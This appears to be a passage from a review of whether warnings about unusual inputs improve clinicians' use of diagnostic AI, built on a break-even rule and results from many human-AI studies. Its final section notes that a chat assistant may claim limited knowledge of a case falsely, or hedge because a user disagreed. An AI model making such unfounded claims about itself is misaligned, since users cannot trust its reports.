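Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) did not test a warning in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, but they report the counts needed to apply the rule. Thirty-two ear, nose and throat clinicians listened to voice recordings, read basic patient information and chose one of seven categories, such as a benign growth or an immobile vocal fold. One to two weeks later, they saw the same cases again, with their first answers and a card showing a model's category. Across 800 assessments, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%, a gain of 56 correct answers.

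The first answer differed from the model's in 429 assessments. The last row of the table follows by subtraction.

| Who was right | Assessments | Switches to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model | 240 | 94 (39.2%) |
| Only the clinician | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |
| Neither | 87 | 33 (37.9%) |

Here *h* is 0.56 and *o* is 0.24. A warning that stopped all switching would have saved 24 correct decisions and lost 94, a net loss of 70, which is larger than the gain of 56 that followed the card. Even a warning that prevented all 24 bad switches would have done net harm if it had also prevented 25 or more of the 94 good ones.

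This is an upper limit on what a blanket warning could achieve with these clinicians, and a designer can calculate it from any trial without a warning by counting good and bad switches. The figures cover all the cases in the study, but a rarity warning would appear on only some of them. If the model did much worse on unusual voices and the clinicians did not, the balance of good and bad switches could be different in those cases.

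The rule also leaves out cases where the person and the model are both right. The clinicians in Hou and colleagues' study abandoned their answer in 5.1% of these cases, or about 15 of 296, without any warning. A warning that doubled that rate would lose another 15 correct answers. The rule also leaves out any correct third answers that a warning might prompt when both are wrong. These seem hard to find, since the model was also wrong in only five of the 99 cases where the clinicians corrected a wrong answer in the second round. The study had no group that reviewed its answers without the card, so some of the changes in both directions may have come from a second look at the case.

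### When one error costs more than the other

So far a lost good switch and a bad switch have counted equally. If a bad switch does *C_b* units of harm and a lost good switch does *C_g*, the rule becomes

net benefit = C_b·o·(b₀ − b₁) − C_g·h·(g₀ − g₁)

In the example with *h* = 0.50 and *o* = 0.30, the warning prevents 60 bad switches and 75 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a bad switch does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a lost good switch. With *h* = *o* = 0.40, the warning is worthwhile if the two harms are equal, but not if a lost good switch does more than 1.33 times as much harm as a bad switch. In the laryngeal study, stopping all switching would be justified only if a bad switch did at least about 3.9 times as much harm as a lost good switch.

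The harm from each kind of error depends on the diagnoses involved, so whether a warning does more good than harm can change from one prediction to the next. Suppose that missing Lyme disease is ten times as bad as treating someone for it needlessly, and that a warning prevents 60 bad switches and 75 good ones. If the model predicts Lyme disease and the clinicians say ringworm, the warning prevents 60 needless courses of antibiotics but causes 75 missed Lyme infections, for a net benefit of 60 − 750 = −690. If the model predicts ringworm and the clinicians say Lyme disease, the warning prevents 60 missed Lyme infections but causes 75 needless courses of antibiotics, for a net benefit of 600 − 75 = +525.

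A rarity warning looks the same in both situations because the software computes it from the photograph, not the predicted diagnosis. A designer could show the warning only when the model predicts the less serious disease. The clinician with the Lyme patient would then have seen no warning.

In Hou and colleagues' study, the patient had a precancerous or malignant growth in 128 of the assessments. Clinicians recognised 53.9% of these growths at first and 75.0% after seeing the card, a gain of 27. In the other 672 assessments, they wrongly suspected such a growth about 17 more times after seeing the card. A warning that sent them back to their first answers would therefore have prevented about 17 false suspicions but caused 27 more missed growths, and a missed cancer is usually the worse mistake. The estimated improvement in recognition is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to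 42 percentage points. All of these patients would still need an examination of the larynx, so the main harm of a missed suspicion would be a delayed diagnosis rather than a final misdiagnosis.

Because missing a dangerous growth is worse than a false alarm, the researchers added a separate alert to the model. They ran the model on each of a patient's recordings and on combinations of them, typically producing seven readings, and the alert fired if at least two in seven indicated a precancerous or malignant growth. In the test set, the alert caught 30 of 35 such growths, compared with 26 for the model's main answer, but it also raised nine more false alarms. The clinicians did not see the alert, so its effect on their decisions is unknown.

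### Is over-reliance the worse mistake?

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) argue in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* that designers should generally worry more about people accepting wrong advice than about people rejecting correct advice. They studied 61 community health workers in rural India who judged advice from mock chatbots, and the workers accepted more than half of the incorrect advice. The researchers reason that a worker who follows wrong advice may give the wrong dose, while one who rejects correct advice falls back on her training, supervisors and colleagues, so the system "has at worst failed to add value".

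But the same paper's introduction describes workers with limited training, little supervision and delayed access to experts, and warns that a missed referral for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, can threaten lives. If a worker is about to miss that referral and a chatbot correctly advises it, falling back on existing care means the patient isn't referred. The Lyme patient was in the same position, because existing care had produced the wrong diagnosis.

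The two sides measure harm against different baselines. When a clinician rejects a correct prediction, the patient is no worse off than in a clinic with no decision support system, but loses the whole benefit of the right diagnosis the system could have provided. Someone who thinks that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it has a reason to use the clinic without the system as the baseline, and so does a company that fears being sued. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, note that a developer might worry more about clinicians' over-reliance because it could leave the developer liable, and they suggest an explicit utility function to weigh over-reliance against under-reliance. However, a developer's liability is a poor guide to how much a patient suffers.

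Another risk is counting the quality of existing care twice. If health workers are usually right on their own, *o* is already large and the rule favours a warning, so the weights should reflect only how bad each wrong outcome is. The fallback argument therefore gives no general reason to treat a bad switch as worse for the patient, though a bad switch may well be worse in particular cases, such as a dangerous drug dose.

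A design that reduces one error without increasing the other would pass the break-even test whatever the values of *h* and *o*. A chatbot that spoke for the health department may have done this in Wadhwa and colleagues' study. On questions with a clear official answer, workers accepted only 1 of its 11 wrong answers, compared with 10 of 18 from a neutral chatbot. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers. With so few decisions, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

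### Warning only where the person is likelier to be right

A designer can also change *h* and *o* by choosing which cases get the warning. Suppose the 1,000 cases with *h* = 0.50 and *o* = 0.30 fall into two groups, and people respond to the warning the same way in both.

| | Model usually better | Person usually better |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 600 | 400 |
| Only the model is right | 400 | 100 |
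| Only the person is right | 100 | 200 |
| Bad switches prevented by a warning | 20 | 40 |
| Good switches lost | 60 | 15 |
| Change in correct decisions | −40 | +25 |

Warning in every case loses 15 correct decisions, but warning only in the second group gains 25. A targeted warning therefore needs estimates of how well both the person and the model would do. Rarity may help estimate the model's performance, but not the person's.

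Low confidence has the same limitation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model was right on 46 and wrong on 76 of the 122 questions where its confidence was low. People who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not, so a warning could have prevented many bad decisions. But a crude warning would raise accuracy only if people alone could answer more than 46 of those questions correctly.

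Confidence can also fail to show who is right in a disagreement. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed alongside 16 AI agents built by different developers. When the players and the agents disagreed, choosing an answer by the agents' reported confidence did little better than chance. These players also had little need for a warning. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion only 1.7% of the time, and failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities.

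Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, built a system that estimates each participant's chance of being right and compares it with the model's, case by case. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts, such as age and occupation.

1. The participant judges 20 cases without help.
2. The software infers if-then rules that reproduce those judgements, and the participant corrects them.
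3. For a new case, the software finds the ten most similar cases in the model's training data and uses the rules to guess how the participant would have answered each one.
4. It compares those guesses with the known answers and averages the results, giving closer cases more weight.

A neighbour at distance *d* gets weight w = 2 / (2 + d), and the remaining weight, 1 − w, goes to a value of 0.5, which represents chance. An identical case therefore contributes 1 if the participant would have got it right and 0 if not, while a case at distance 2 contributes 0.75 or 0.25. The software then compares the average of these contributions with the model's confidence.

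In a test with 30 people, the method correctly identified whether the person or the model was right in 76.4% of the cases where only one of them was. A rule of trusting the model whenever its confidence exceeded 70% did so in 66.7% of those cases.

The main experiment analysed 289 participants in five groups. The model was 70% accurate on the cases they saw.

| What participants saw | Final accuracy |
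|---|---|
| No model | 72.1% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 72.0% |
| Prediction and both estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| Prediction, but only after a first answer if the person was likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| Explanation, with the prediction hidden if the person was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

All three targeted designs did better than showing confidence alone, although the difference was statistically significant only for the one that asked for a first answer. They did better mainly because participants rejected more wrong predictions, without rejecting significantly more correct ones overall. But when the software estimated that the person was more likely to be right and the model was actually correct, participants did worse with the prediction hidden than in the other two targeted designs. Ma and colleagues also suspect that these participants grew sceptical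 of the model in general because they so often could not see its answer.

The method would work especially poorly for rare inputs. If all ten neighbours were at distance 6, each would have a weight of 0.25, and even a participant who got them all right would score only 62.5%. The low score would reflect missing evidence more than a lack of skill. A dermatologist who has treated hundreds of patients with dark skin may be very good at cases that the training data lacks. Her own record of first answers and confirmed diagnoses would be a better guide, if the hospital kept one.

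Srinivasan and Thomason target the user's state of mind instead. In their experiments, each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave a first answer, saw the assistant's prediction with a confidence score, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Lay participants answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. In most of the experiments, the assistant was a simulation whose accuracy the researchers controlled.

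Trust strongly affected reliance. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers then ran five experiments on interventions based on the latest trust rating.

- **Supporting explanations when trust was below 5** cut under-reliance by 13–31% at those moments and raised accuracy by 10–19%. Showing them all the time made doctors less accurate.
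- **Reasons the prediction might be wrong, when trust was above 8,** cut over-reliance by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%. These counter-explanations are the nearest equivalent to a warning. They were less useful when participants saw them every time.
- **Both kinds of explanation, each at its own trust level,** gave the best overall accuracy for lay participants and doctors alike.
- **A ten-second pause before the final answer** reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce under-reliance when trust was low.
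- **A real language model using both kinds of explanation** raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8% at moments of low or high trust.

The most useful lesson for rarity warnings is to withhold them from users who already distrust the system. The doctors with low trust rejected two thirds of the correct diagnoses they disagreed with, and another reason for doubt would probably lead them to reject more.

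Trust is still only a rough guide to when to show a warning. As Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge, a user who trusts a model highly may be right to do so if it is much more accurate than they are. Their summary measure adds the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, which treats *h* and *o* as equal. With the proportions from the laryngeal study, a warning that cut over-reliance by 10 points and raised under-reliance by 7 would improve that measure while making decisions less accurate. Their results don't depend on this assumption, because accuracy rose as well.

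The approach would be hard to use in a clinic. Doctors seldom learn the true diagnosis straight away, and few would rate their trust after every patient. When the researchers tried to infer trust from earlier interactions, none of their five methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

### Judging the policy and judging the case

Even a well-targeted warning will fail some people because, as Ma and colleagues point out, whichever of the person or model is more likely to be right can still be wrong in a particular case where the other is right.

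In the group of 400 cases where people usually do better than the model, the warning prevents 40 mistakes and causes 15. Nobody can tell in advance which patients the warning will help and which it will harm, so it is the right policy for the whole group, even though it leaves 15 patients with a worse diagnosis.

We therefore can't tell from the Lyme case alone whether the warning was a mistake. If clinicians alone diagnosed 85% of such rashes correctly and the model 78%, even a crude warning would be good policy, even though it failed this patient. If clinicians diagnosed only 60% correctly, the same warning would be bad policy, even if it sometimes stopped someone from accepting a wrong prediction.

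The answer also depends on which cases count as "such rashes". A warning could help on average across all rare inputs and still do harm for ring-shaped rashes on dark skin. A designer who has the data to treat those rashes separately should do so, because the average benefit doesn't justify a warning that does harm there. But narrower groups contain fewer cases, and with only a dozen photographs the estimates of *h* and *o* would be little better than guesses.

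Hospitals that review warnings only after complaints will see the harm warnings do but miss the benefit. When a warning stops a doctor from switching to the model's correct diagnosis, it leaves a record of a correct prediction, a warning and a wrong diagnosis. But nobody investigates when a warning stops a doctor from giving up a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one, because the patient is satisfied. Reviewers need to look at all the warned cases, including the ones that went well.

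Designers should also check whom the warning harms. In the clinic example, patients with dark skin were much more likely than others to trigger it. A net gain across the clinic could hide a net loss among these patients, so designers should work out the balance for them separately.

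## Wording and presenting the warning

Whether a rarity warning passes the break-even test depends on how people react to it. The designer can influence their reaction through the warning's wording and timing, and by showing or hiding the prediction. A good design would make people less willing to accept wrong predictions but no less willing to accept right ones. Many experiments have concentrated on wrong predictions, so they are weaker evidence about patients like the clinician's than they first appear.

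### How people treat unusual cases without a warning

A warning can help most if people would otherwise trust the model at least as much on unusual cases as on ordinary ones. Two studies from 2021 tested whether people do this and got conflicting results.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, gave participants a model's predictions about whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Participants agreed with the model less often when a defendant differed from those in the training data, for example by being younger, and this was also true when they saw wrong predictions. But when participants guessed people's professions from short biographies, they agreed with the model more often on cases that differed from the training data.

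Liu and colleagues had expected people to reject more correct predictions on unfamiliar cases too, because a model can be right for reasons that make no sense to people. Where that happens, people are already sticking with wrong answers when the model is right, even before anyone adds a warning.

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied how people rely on a model under covariate shift, after which the model can still be right. People relied on the model more on the out-of-distribution cases, although it performed worse on them. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a paper on content moderation, cites this result as surprising.

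Later work suggests that people often don't adapt much in either direction. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give it the same weight every time, whether or not they know something useful that the algorithm doesn't. A designer therefore has to measure how people treat unusual cases in the specific task. If they already discount the model on those cases, a warning may prevent few bad switches.

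### A bare rarity warning

*Warnings and Endorsements* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of a rarity warning. Participants in its online experiments received an algorithm's numerical predictions and could adjust them. Some cases resembled the algorithm's training data (inliers) and others did not (outliers). Ideally, participants would have made larger adjustments on the outliers.

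Suppose an algorithm's price estimates are $5,000 too low for ordinary houses (inliers) and $50,000 too low for houses unlike any it has seen (outliers). Someone who adds $20,000 to every estimate is then $15,000 too high on the inliers and $30,000 too low on the outliers. Participants in the first experiment made this kind of mistake. Those who saw a mixture of inliers and outliers ended up 143% to 176% further from the optimal prediction than those who saw only one kind.

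In a second experiment, the researchers added a warning when a case's features made it an outlier. The warning brought participants 35% closer to the optimal prediction on average. An endorsement, a message marking a case as an inlier, brought them 28% closer, and using both messages brought them 49% closer. In a third experiment, the messages still worked when some cases lay just outside the range of the training data.

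These large effects show that people can use a message about rarity. It is much less clear that people who see the message would leave correct predictions unadjusted. The reported averages don't show whether the algorithm was ever right on an outlier. The researchers define the ideal response as a larger adjustment for outliers, so a warning that makes people adjust more moves them towards the ideal. But if a prediction on an outlier is exactly right, the ideal adjustment is zero, and the same warning pushes people away from the correct answer.

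Diagnosis also leaves less room for compromise. Someone who doubts a correct price estimate can adjust it by a few thousand dollars and still be close. The clinician has to choose between ringworm and Lyme disease, so a small increase in doubt can be enough to make them reject a correct prediction and lose its whole benefit.

Endorsements create a different risk, because they could make the model's mistakes harder to catch. In the clinic with 10,000 patients, the software would endorse the 9,350 predictions that did not trigger a warning, including 754 that were wrong. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions, and endorsements may have the same effect. An endorsement could protect good switches on ordinary cases, but the Lyme patient would never get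 one because that case is a rare input.

There is less evidence from doctors. Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, showed eight physicians mock-ups of a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Some of the X-rays appeared to be of children, and for some of those the mock-ups showed a warning in a red box that the image differed from the training data.

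All four non-radiologist physicians wanted this alert, but only one of the four radiologists did. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists depend more on the model and so have more use for a sign that it is less reliable. Four participants disregarded the model's suggestion because of the alert, and one said it "made me sort of discount what the AI had to say". Another was annoyed that the AI was "making an excuse for itself", and a third had to read the alert several times to understand it. A longer version, with examples of typical training images, was mostly no more helpful.

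The alerts appeared on both correct and wrong predictions, but with eight physicians and one X-ray for each combination, the study was too small to show how many correct predictions the alert led people to reject. A follow-up with 33 radiologists did not include the rarity alert, and its alerts for unusually high or low confidence did not improve accuracy.

Radensky and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), *Misplaced Trust*, in which some participants received information about the model's training data. When the image was abnormal, this information made participants less likely to follow wrong recommendations but no more accurate overall. They may have rejected more correct recommendations too, which is the same harm as in the Lyme case.

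### A general warning about errors

A designer can remind every user that the model makes mistakes, instead of warning only about rare inputs. The disclaimer below a chatbot's answer is an example.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples. Most participants classified 60 images with an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake, then 25 without help. In the first experiment, some participants learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but participants who learned how often the AI was wrong followed fewer of its wrong suggestions and were less likely to repeat its mistake when they later worked alone.

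In the second experiment, a general message about possible errors and biases also reduced this carry-over. The third experiment added a group that never had the AI's help. Participants with the AI made more errors than this group, even though the warning partly protected them.

That last result limits what a designer can learn from the experiments about good switches. People did best without the AI, so they had little to lose by rejecting its suggestions. In the break-even rule, *o* was probably large compared with *h*, so even a crude warning should help. The clinician, by contrast, needed the model's answer.

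General warnings can also have no effect on decisions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allows machine advice in the courtroom only with a set of warnings. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* describes a test of these warnings on 878 people with jury experience, who considered fifty past cases. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, but not their bail decisions. Simpler language and a statement of the model's low accuracy made essentially no difference. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

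Telling people a model's overall accuracy can still help when the model is bad. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants judged whether game-show contestants were lying. With a poor AI adviser they did worse than they would have alone, but their performance recovered once they learned how poor it was. It is harder for a rarity warning to help, because the model may be right on 78% of the warned cases.

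### The model's record on similar cases

A user who is told only that a case is rare has a reason to doubt the model but doesn't know how much to doubt it. The designer could instead report how often the model was right on similar past cases. If it was right on 78% of them, the user learns that the model is less accurate than usual on such cases but still right most of the time.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for doctors. It draws on an experiment with 272 members of the public, reported in full in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). Participants used facts such as age, education and working hours to judge whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. They practised on 10 cases and then judged 40 for a bonus, learning after each one whether they had been right. The model was right on 80% of the cases.

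To find "similar" people, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. They used a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. For each new person, the screen showed the share of people in the same group on whom the main model had been right, labeled "accuracy for similar individuals". The tree could tell the main model's right predictions from its wrong ones only 66% of the time, on data balanced so that guessing would score 50%.

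The table gives final accuracy and the odds of following the model, relative to those of participants who saw only the prediction. The odds are the share of predictions people followed divided by the share they did not. If someone follows 80% of predictions, the odds are 4, and doubling the odds means following about 89%.

| What participants saw | Final accuracy | Odds of following a correct prediction | Odds of following a wrong prediction with a low score | Odds of following a wrong prediction with a high score |
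|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The "score" in the last two columns is either the confidence or the accuracy for similar individuals. The researchers chose cases where both figures were above 80% or both were below 80%. Participants in the other groups judged the same cases without seeing either figure. For the group that saw only the overall accuracy, neither change on wrong predictions was statistically significant.

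Showing people the model's accuracy for similar individuals made them much more likely to follow the model when it was right. This is encouraging because the main danger of a bare rarity warning is that it makes people less likely to follow correct predictions. People also became less likely to follow wrong predictions with a low score but more likely to follow wrong ones with a high score, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Most of the improvement therefore came from people accepting more correct predictions.

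In Gurney and colleagues' experiment, when the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw the record on similar cases followed the AI less than people who saw its confidence score, but more than people who saw only its prediction. The difference between the record and the confidence score was not statistically significant, and the confidence group had slightly higher final accuracy. Gurney and colleagues describe the record as especially valuable in these cases, but their figures give little reason to prefer it to a confidence score. The figures do give a good reason to show some information about the individual case.

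It also leaves out how people responded to correct predictions with low scores, which matters most for the Lyme patient, whose prediction would have been one of these. Behzad and colleagues separate the wrong predictions by score but combine all the correct ones. The large increase in following correct predictions may have come entirely from those with high scores, and people may have rejected more of those with low scores. A designer who repeats the experiment should report the results for high-scoring and low-scoring correct predictions separately.

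In a clinic, the record should come from patients whose photographs the model never trained on, or it will make the model look more accurate than it is. The second model learned from the first model's mistakes on its own training data, where the first model was right 90% of the time instead of 80%.

A designer can also describe the model's weak spots. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 participants who looked for fake reviews or classified satellite images and birds. Descriptions of how the AI performed on particular groups of cases could improve accuracy. The benefit depended on whether people could already spot the AI's failures and whether they could correct them.

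The descriptions also made people rely more on the AI in cases without a description. Rarity warnings might have the same side effect, because people could take the absence of a warning as a sign that the prediction is safe. For ordinary patients, this would produce more good switches and more bad ones, and a trial limited to cases with warnings would not detect either increase.

### Showing the nearest training examples

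The software can display the training cases most similar to the current one and let the user judge their relevance, instead of summarising the training data in a sentence or a number. Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, built such a display for a model that sorts heartbeats into four types from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

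The display works as follows.

1. The software finds the training heartbeats nearest to the new one, as a distance-based rarity score does.
2. It shows how many of these neighbours belong to each type and how similar each one is.
3. The physician can lay the neighbours' traces over the new one to compare their shapes, or edit the new trace and see whether the neighbours and the prediction change.

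Fourteen physicians thought aloud while using this display and another that marked which parts of the heartbeat had influenced the prediction. With the second display, they often talked themselves into wrong predictions by looking for features to justify them. The nearest examples in the first display helped them work out whether the model was unsure because the heartbeat was ambiguous or because it had not learned to tell the types apart. A warning that the heartbeat is rare can't show them which on its own. The distinction matters because physicians have more reason to trust their own first answer over the model's if the model has not learned the difference, but not if the heartbeat is ambiguous.

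These findings describe how physicians reasoned but don't show how often anyone rejected a correct prediction. In testing, the model was right on 70.4% of heartbeats of the rarest type, which made up 0.8% of all heartbeats, and on 99.6% of normal ones. A warning on every heartbeat of the rarest type would therefore have accompanied a correct prediction about seven times in ten.

Showing the clinician the nearest training examples could be misleading in the case of the Lyme patient. If the training data contains only a dozen ring-shaped rashes on dark skin, most of the nearest photographs may show lighter skin. The clinician would see how little the model had to learn from, but might also conclude that the patient's rash doesn't look like Lyme disease, because Lyme rashes look different on lighter skin.

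### Training people before they start

A warning during a consultation has to be short, so a designer might explain the model's limits beforehand. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises two studies by Chiang and Yin (2021, 2022), which found that a brief session explaining that a model can perform differently on different data reduced over-reliance on out-of-distribution cases, and that tutorials in a suitable form helped some people rely on models more appropriately. The first finding covers only over-reliance, so it doesn't show whether the session also made people reject correct predictions.

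Later research gives some reason to worry about that. Gaole He and colleagues had 249 people answer multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI. Those who overrated their ability relied too little on the AI. The researchers then tested a tutorial that showed people the correct answers and explained why their own were wrong. People who had overrated themselves came to rely on the AI somewhat more appropriately. But people who had underrated themselves did significantly worse after the tutorial, perhaps because they learned they were better than they had thought and started to feel superior to the AI.

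*To Err Is AI!* (He, 2024) tested a different kind of training, in which people examined an AI system critically to find its faults. Afterwards they relied on it less overall, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses so early. The training was meant to make reliance more appropriate, but a general fall in reliance helps only if people are more accurate than the model.

Training before a rarity warning should therefore cover the user's own accuracy as well as the model's. Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated how good their own information was. Teaching users only about the model's faults would not correct that mistake and might make it worse. For a clinician, the most useful lesson might be that a patient who is unusual for the model can also be difficult for the clinician.

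### Requiring a first answer or imposing a delay

Another approach is to slow people down so that they think about the case for themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways to do this, which it calls cognitive forcing functions. In the first, participants saw the AI's recommendation only if they asked for it. In the second, they had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, and could then change it. In the third, they had to wait for the recommendation to appear.

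These measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did. However, people performed better with the designs they liked and trusted less. The measures most helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy thinking hard about problems. Not everyone in a busy clinic is like that, and even those who are may not want a delay before every diagnosis.

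The main finding is about wrong recommendations, so it doesn't show how the measures affect people's willingness to switch from a wrong answer to the model's right one. The experiment by Ma and colleagues is more reassuring, because asking people for their own answer first when they were more likely than the model to be right improved overall accuracy.

If the prediction is shown only on request, a clinician who is confident of ringworm might never ask for it, and would then miss the correct diagnosis. Asking for a first answer would not help the Lyme patient, because the clinician had already settled on ringworm. It might make that answer harder to give up, although it would let the hospital record good and bad switches. A delay might help if the clinician used the time to look at the rash again, but it would probably achieve little if the clinician had already decided.

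Combining one of these measures with the rarity warning would limit the delay to 650 of the clinic's 10,000 patients, but most of the extra effort would still go to checking correct predictions.

### Hiding the prediction

The strongest measure is to withhold the prediction and leave the decision to the person, which researchers call selective prediction or deferral. In the affected cases, this prevents good switches as well as bad ones, since nobody can switch to an answer they haven't seen.

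In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi and colleagues (2022) gave people a wildlife conservation task and varied whether they saw the AI's prediction and whether they learned that the system had deferred to them. People did significantly better when they learned about the deferral but did not see the prediction. This result covers the cases that the system handed over because it rated the AI as likely to be unreliable. It doesn't show how much accuracy people lost by not seeing the prediction in those cases where the AI was right.

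In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested deferral on 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. A patient may have any combination of them, and each needs its own treatment. The model scored each cause separately, so the software could hide one prediction and show the other two.

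Each clinician treated three patients without help, then six with AI. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either every prediction or only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld one. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so that they would not be testing a particular error detector. They withheld every wrong prediction and enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the total.

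On these decisions, clinicians without the AI chose the right treatment 62% of the time. Accuracy fell to 50% when they saw the model's mostly wrong predictions, and hiding the predictions only partly restored it. Clinicians who saw the deferral message also more often failed to treat conditions that needed treatment than they did without the AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

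The researchers had made the clinicians confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Some may still have assumed that a condition was absent when the AI gave no output about it. The researchers note that in respiratory failure, leaving a condition untreated may do more harm than treating one the patient doesn't have. The same is true of Lyme disease.

The results combine the wrong predictions with the few correct ones, so they don't show how clinicians did when the hidden prediction was right. A rarity rule would also hide a very different mix, since about 89% of the predictions with a warning in the clinic example are correct, while about 89% of those withheld in the experiment were wrong. If hiding mostly wrong predictions still left clinicians less accurate than they were without the AI, hiding mostly correct ones is unlikely to be a good default.

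The case for hiding predictions is stronger when the model is uncertain. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher reported that people became more accurate when the AI was confident but less accurate when it was uncertain. Low confidence is usually a better sign of error than rarity, so a rule based on confidence should hide fewer correct predictions for every wrong one it hides.

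Physicians disagree about whether they want to see a suggestion when the AI is less reliable. When Radensky and colleagues asked six of their participants, two said no and the other four still wanted one in at least some circumstances. A compromise is to hide the prediction until the clinician asks for it, but that brings back the risk that a confident clinician never asks. Withholding information from a professional also raises a question about autonomy.

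### Two wordings for the clinician

The original warning read, "This system learned from few patients like this one. Treat its suggestion with caution." The first sentence is true and useful. The second encourages clinicians to doubt the model's answer but not their own first answer, although they may be just as unfamiliar with such rashes. The two versions below keep the fact about the training data and replace the advice.

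The first gives the record on similar cases:

> "This system was trained on few photographs of rashes on dark skin. In 40 confirmed cases like this one, its diagnosis was right 31 times, while clinicians working without it were right 24 times."

The figures are invented to match the 78% and 60% used earlier. They give the clinician a good reason to take the prediction of Lyme disease seriously. If clinicians had been right 36 times, the same format would favour the first answer, so it doesn't always steer people towards the model. The experiment by Behzad and colleagues supports the general approach, because people who saw the record followed more of the correct predictions. The line about clinicians is meant to correct overconfidence, which a statement about the model alone can't do.

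The 40 cases are hard to find. They must be confirmed, they must not come from the training data, and somebody must have recorded what clinicians would have said without the system. Even then, 31 out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 62% to 88%. Ideally the record would cover only cases where the model predicted Lyme disease, since it may be right more often when it predicts Lyme disease than ringworm, but that would leave even fewer cases.

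The second version asks for a new examination:

> "This system was trained on few photographs of rashes on dark skin, but its diagnosis may still be right. Before deciding, please look at the rash again and compare it with these photographs of Lyme disease and ringworm on dark skin."

A hospital can use this version before it has any record, as long as it can find good reference photographs. They should come from a medical atlas or a similar source, not the training data, which contains few suitable ones. The second sentence is meant to keep clinicians from disregarding the model because of the alert, as some of Radensky and colleagues' participants did. The third applies equally to both diagnoses, so it doesn't send the clinician back to an unchecked first answer, which was the objection to the original warning. It also gives the clinician information about the patient's rash, which neither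 the original warning nor the record can do.

The evidence for this version is weaker. It rests mainly on the 14 physicians who reasoned better with examples in front of them, and those examples came from the model's training data. This version also takes more time. If each comparison takes a minute, the clinic will spend almost eleven hours on them for every 10,000 patients, mostly confirming predictions that were right. Clinicians who see the message often may stop looking at the photographs, and the message would then have much the same effect as the original warning.

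## Conversational assistants that cast doubt on their own answers

Designers write messages like those two in advance, and the software only determines when to show them. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude composes any warning as part of its reply, using a language model that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. It has no fixed message or threshold, so the same case can get a warning in one conversation and none in the next. A warning can also appear because the user has just disagreed, whether or not the case is rare.

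### What an assistant can report about its training

Suppose the clinician describes the rash to a chat assistant, which suggests Lyme disease but adds, "I have seen little about this." A rarity score would support that statement by comparing the photograph with stored training data, but a chat assistant usually has no access to its training data. Training changed the model's internal settings and left it no documents to search. The model therefore predicts the statement the same way it predicts the diagnosis, and the statement may be false.

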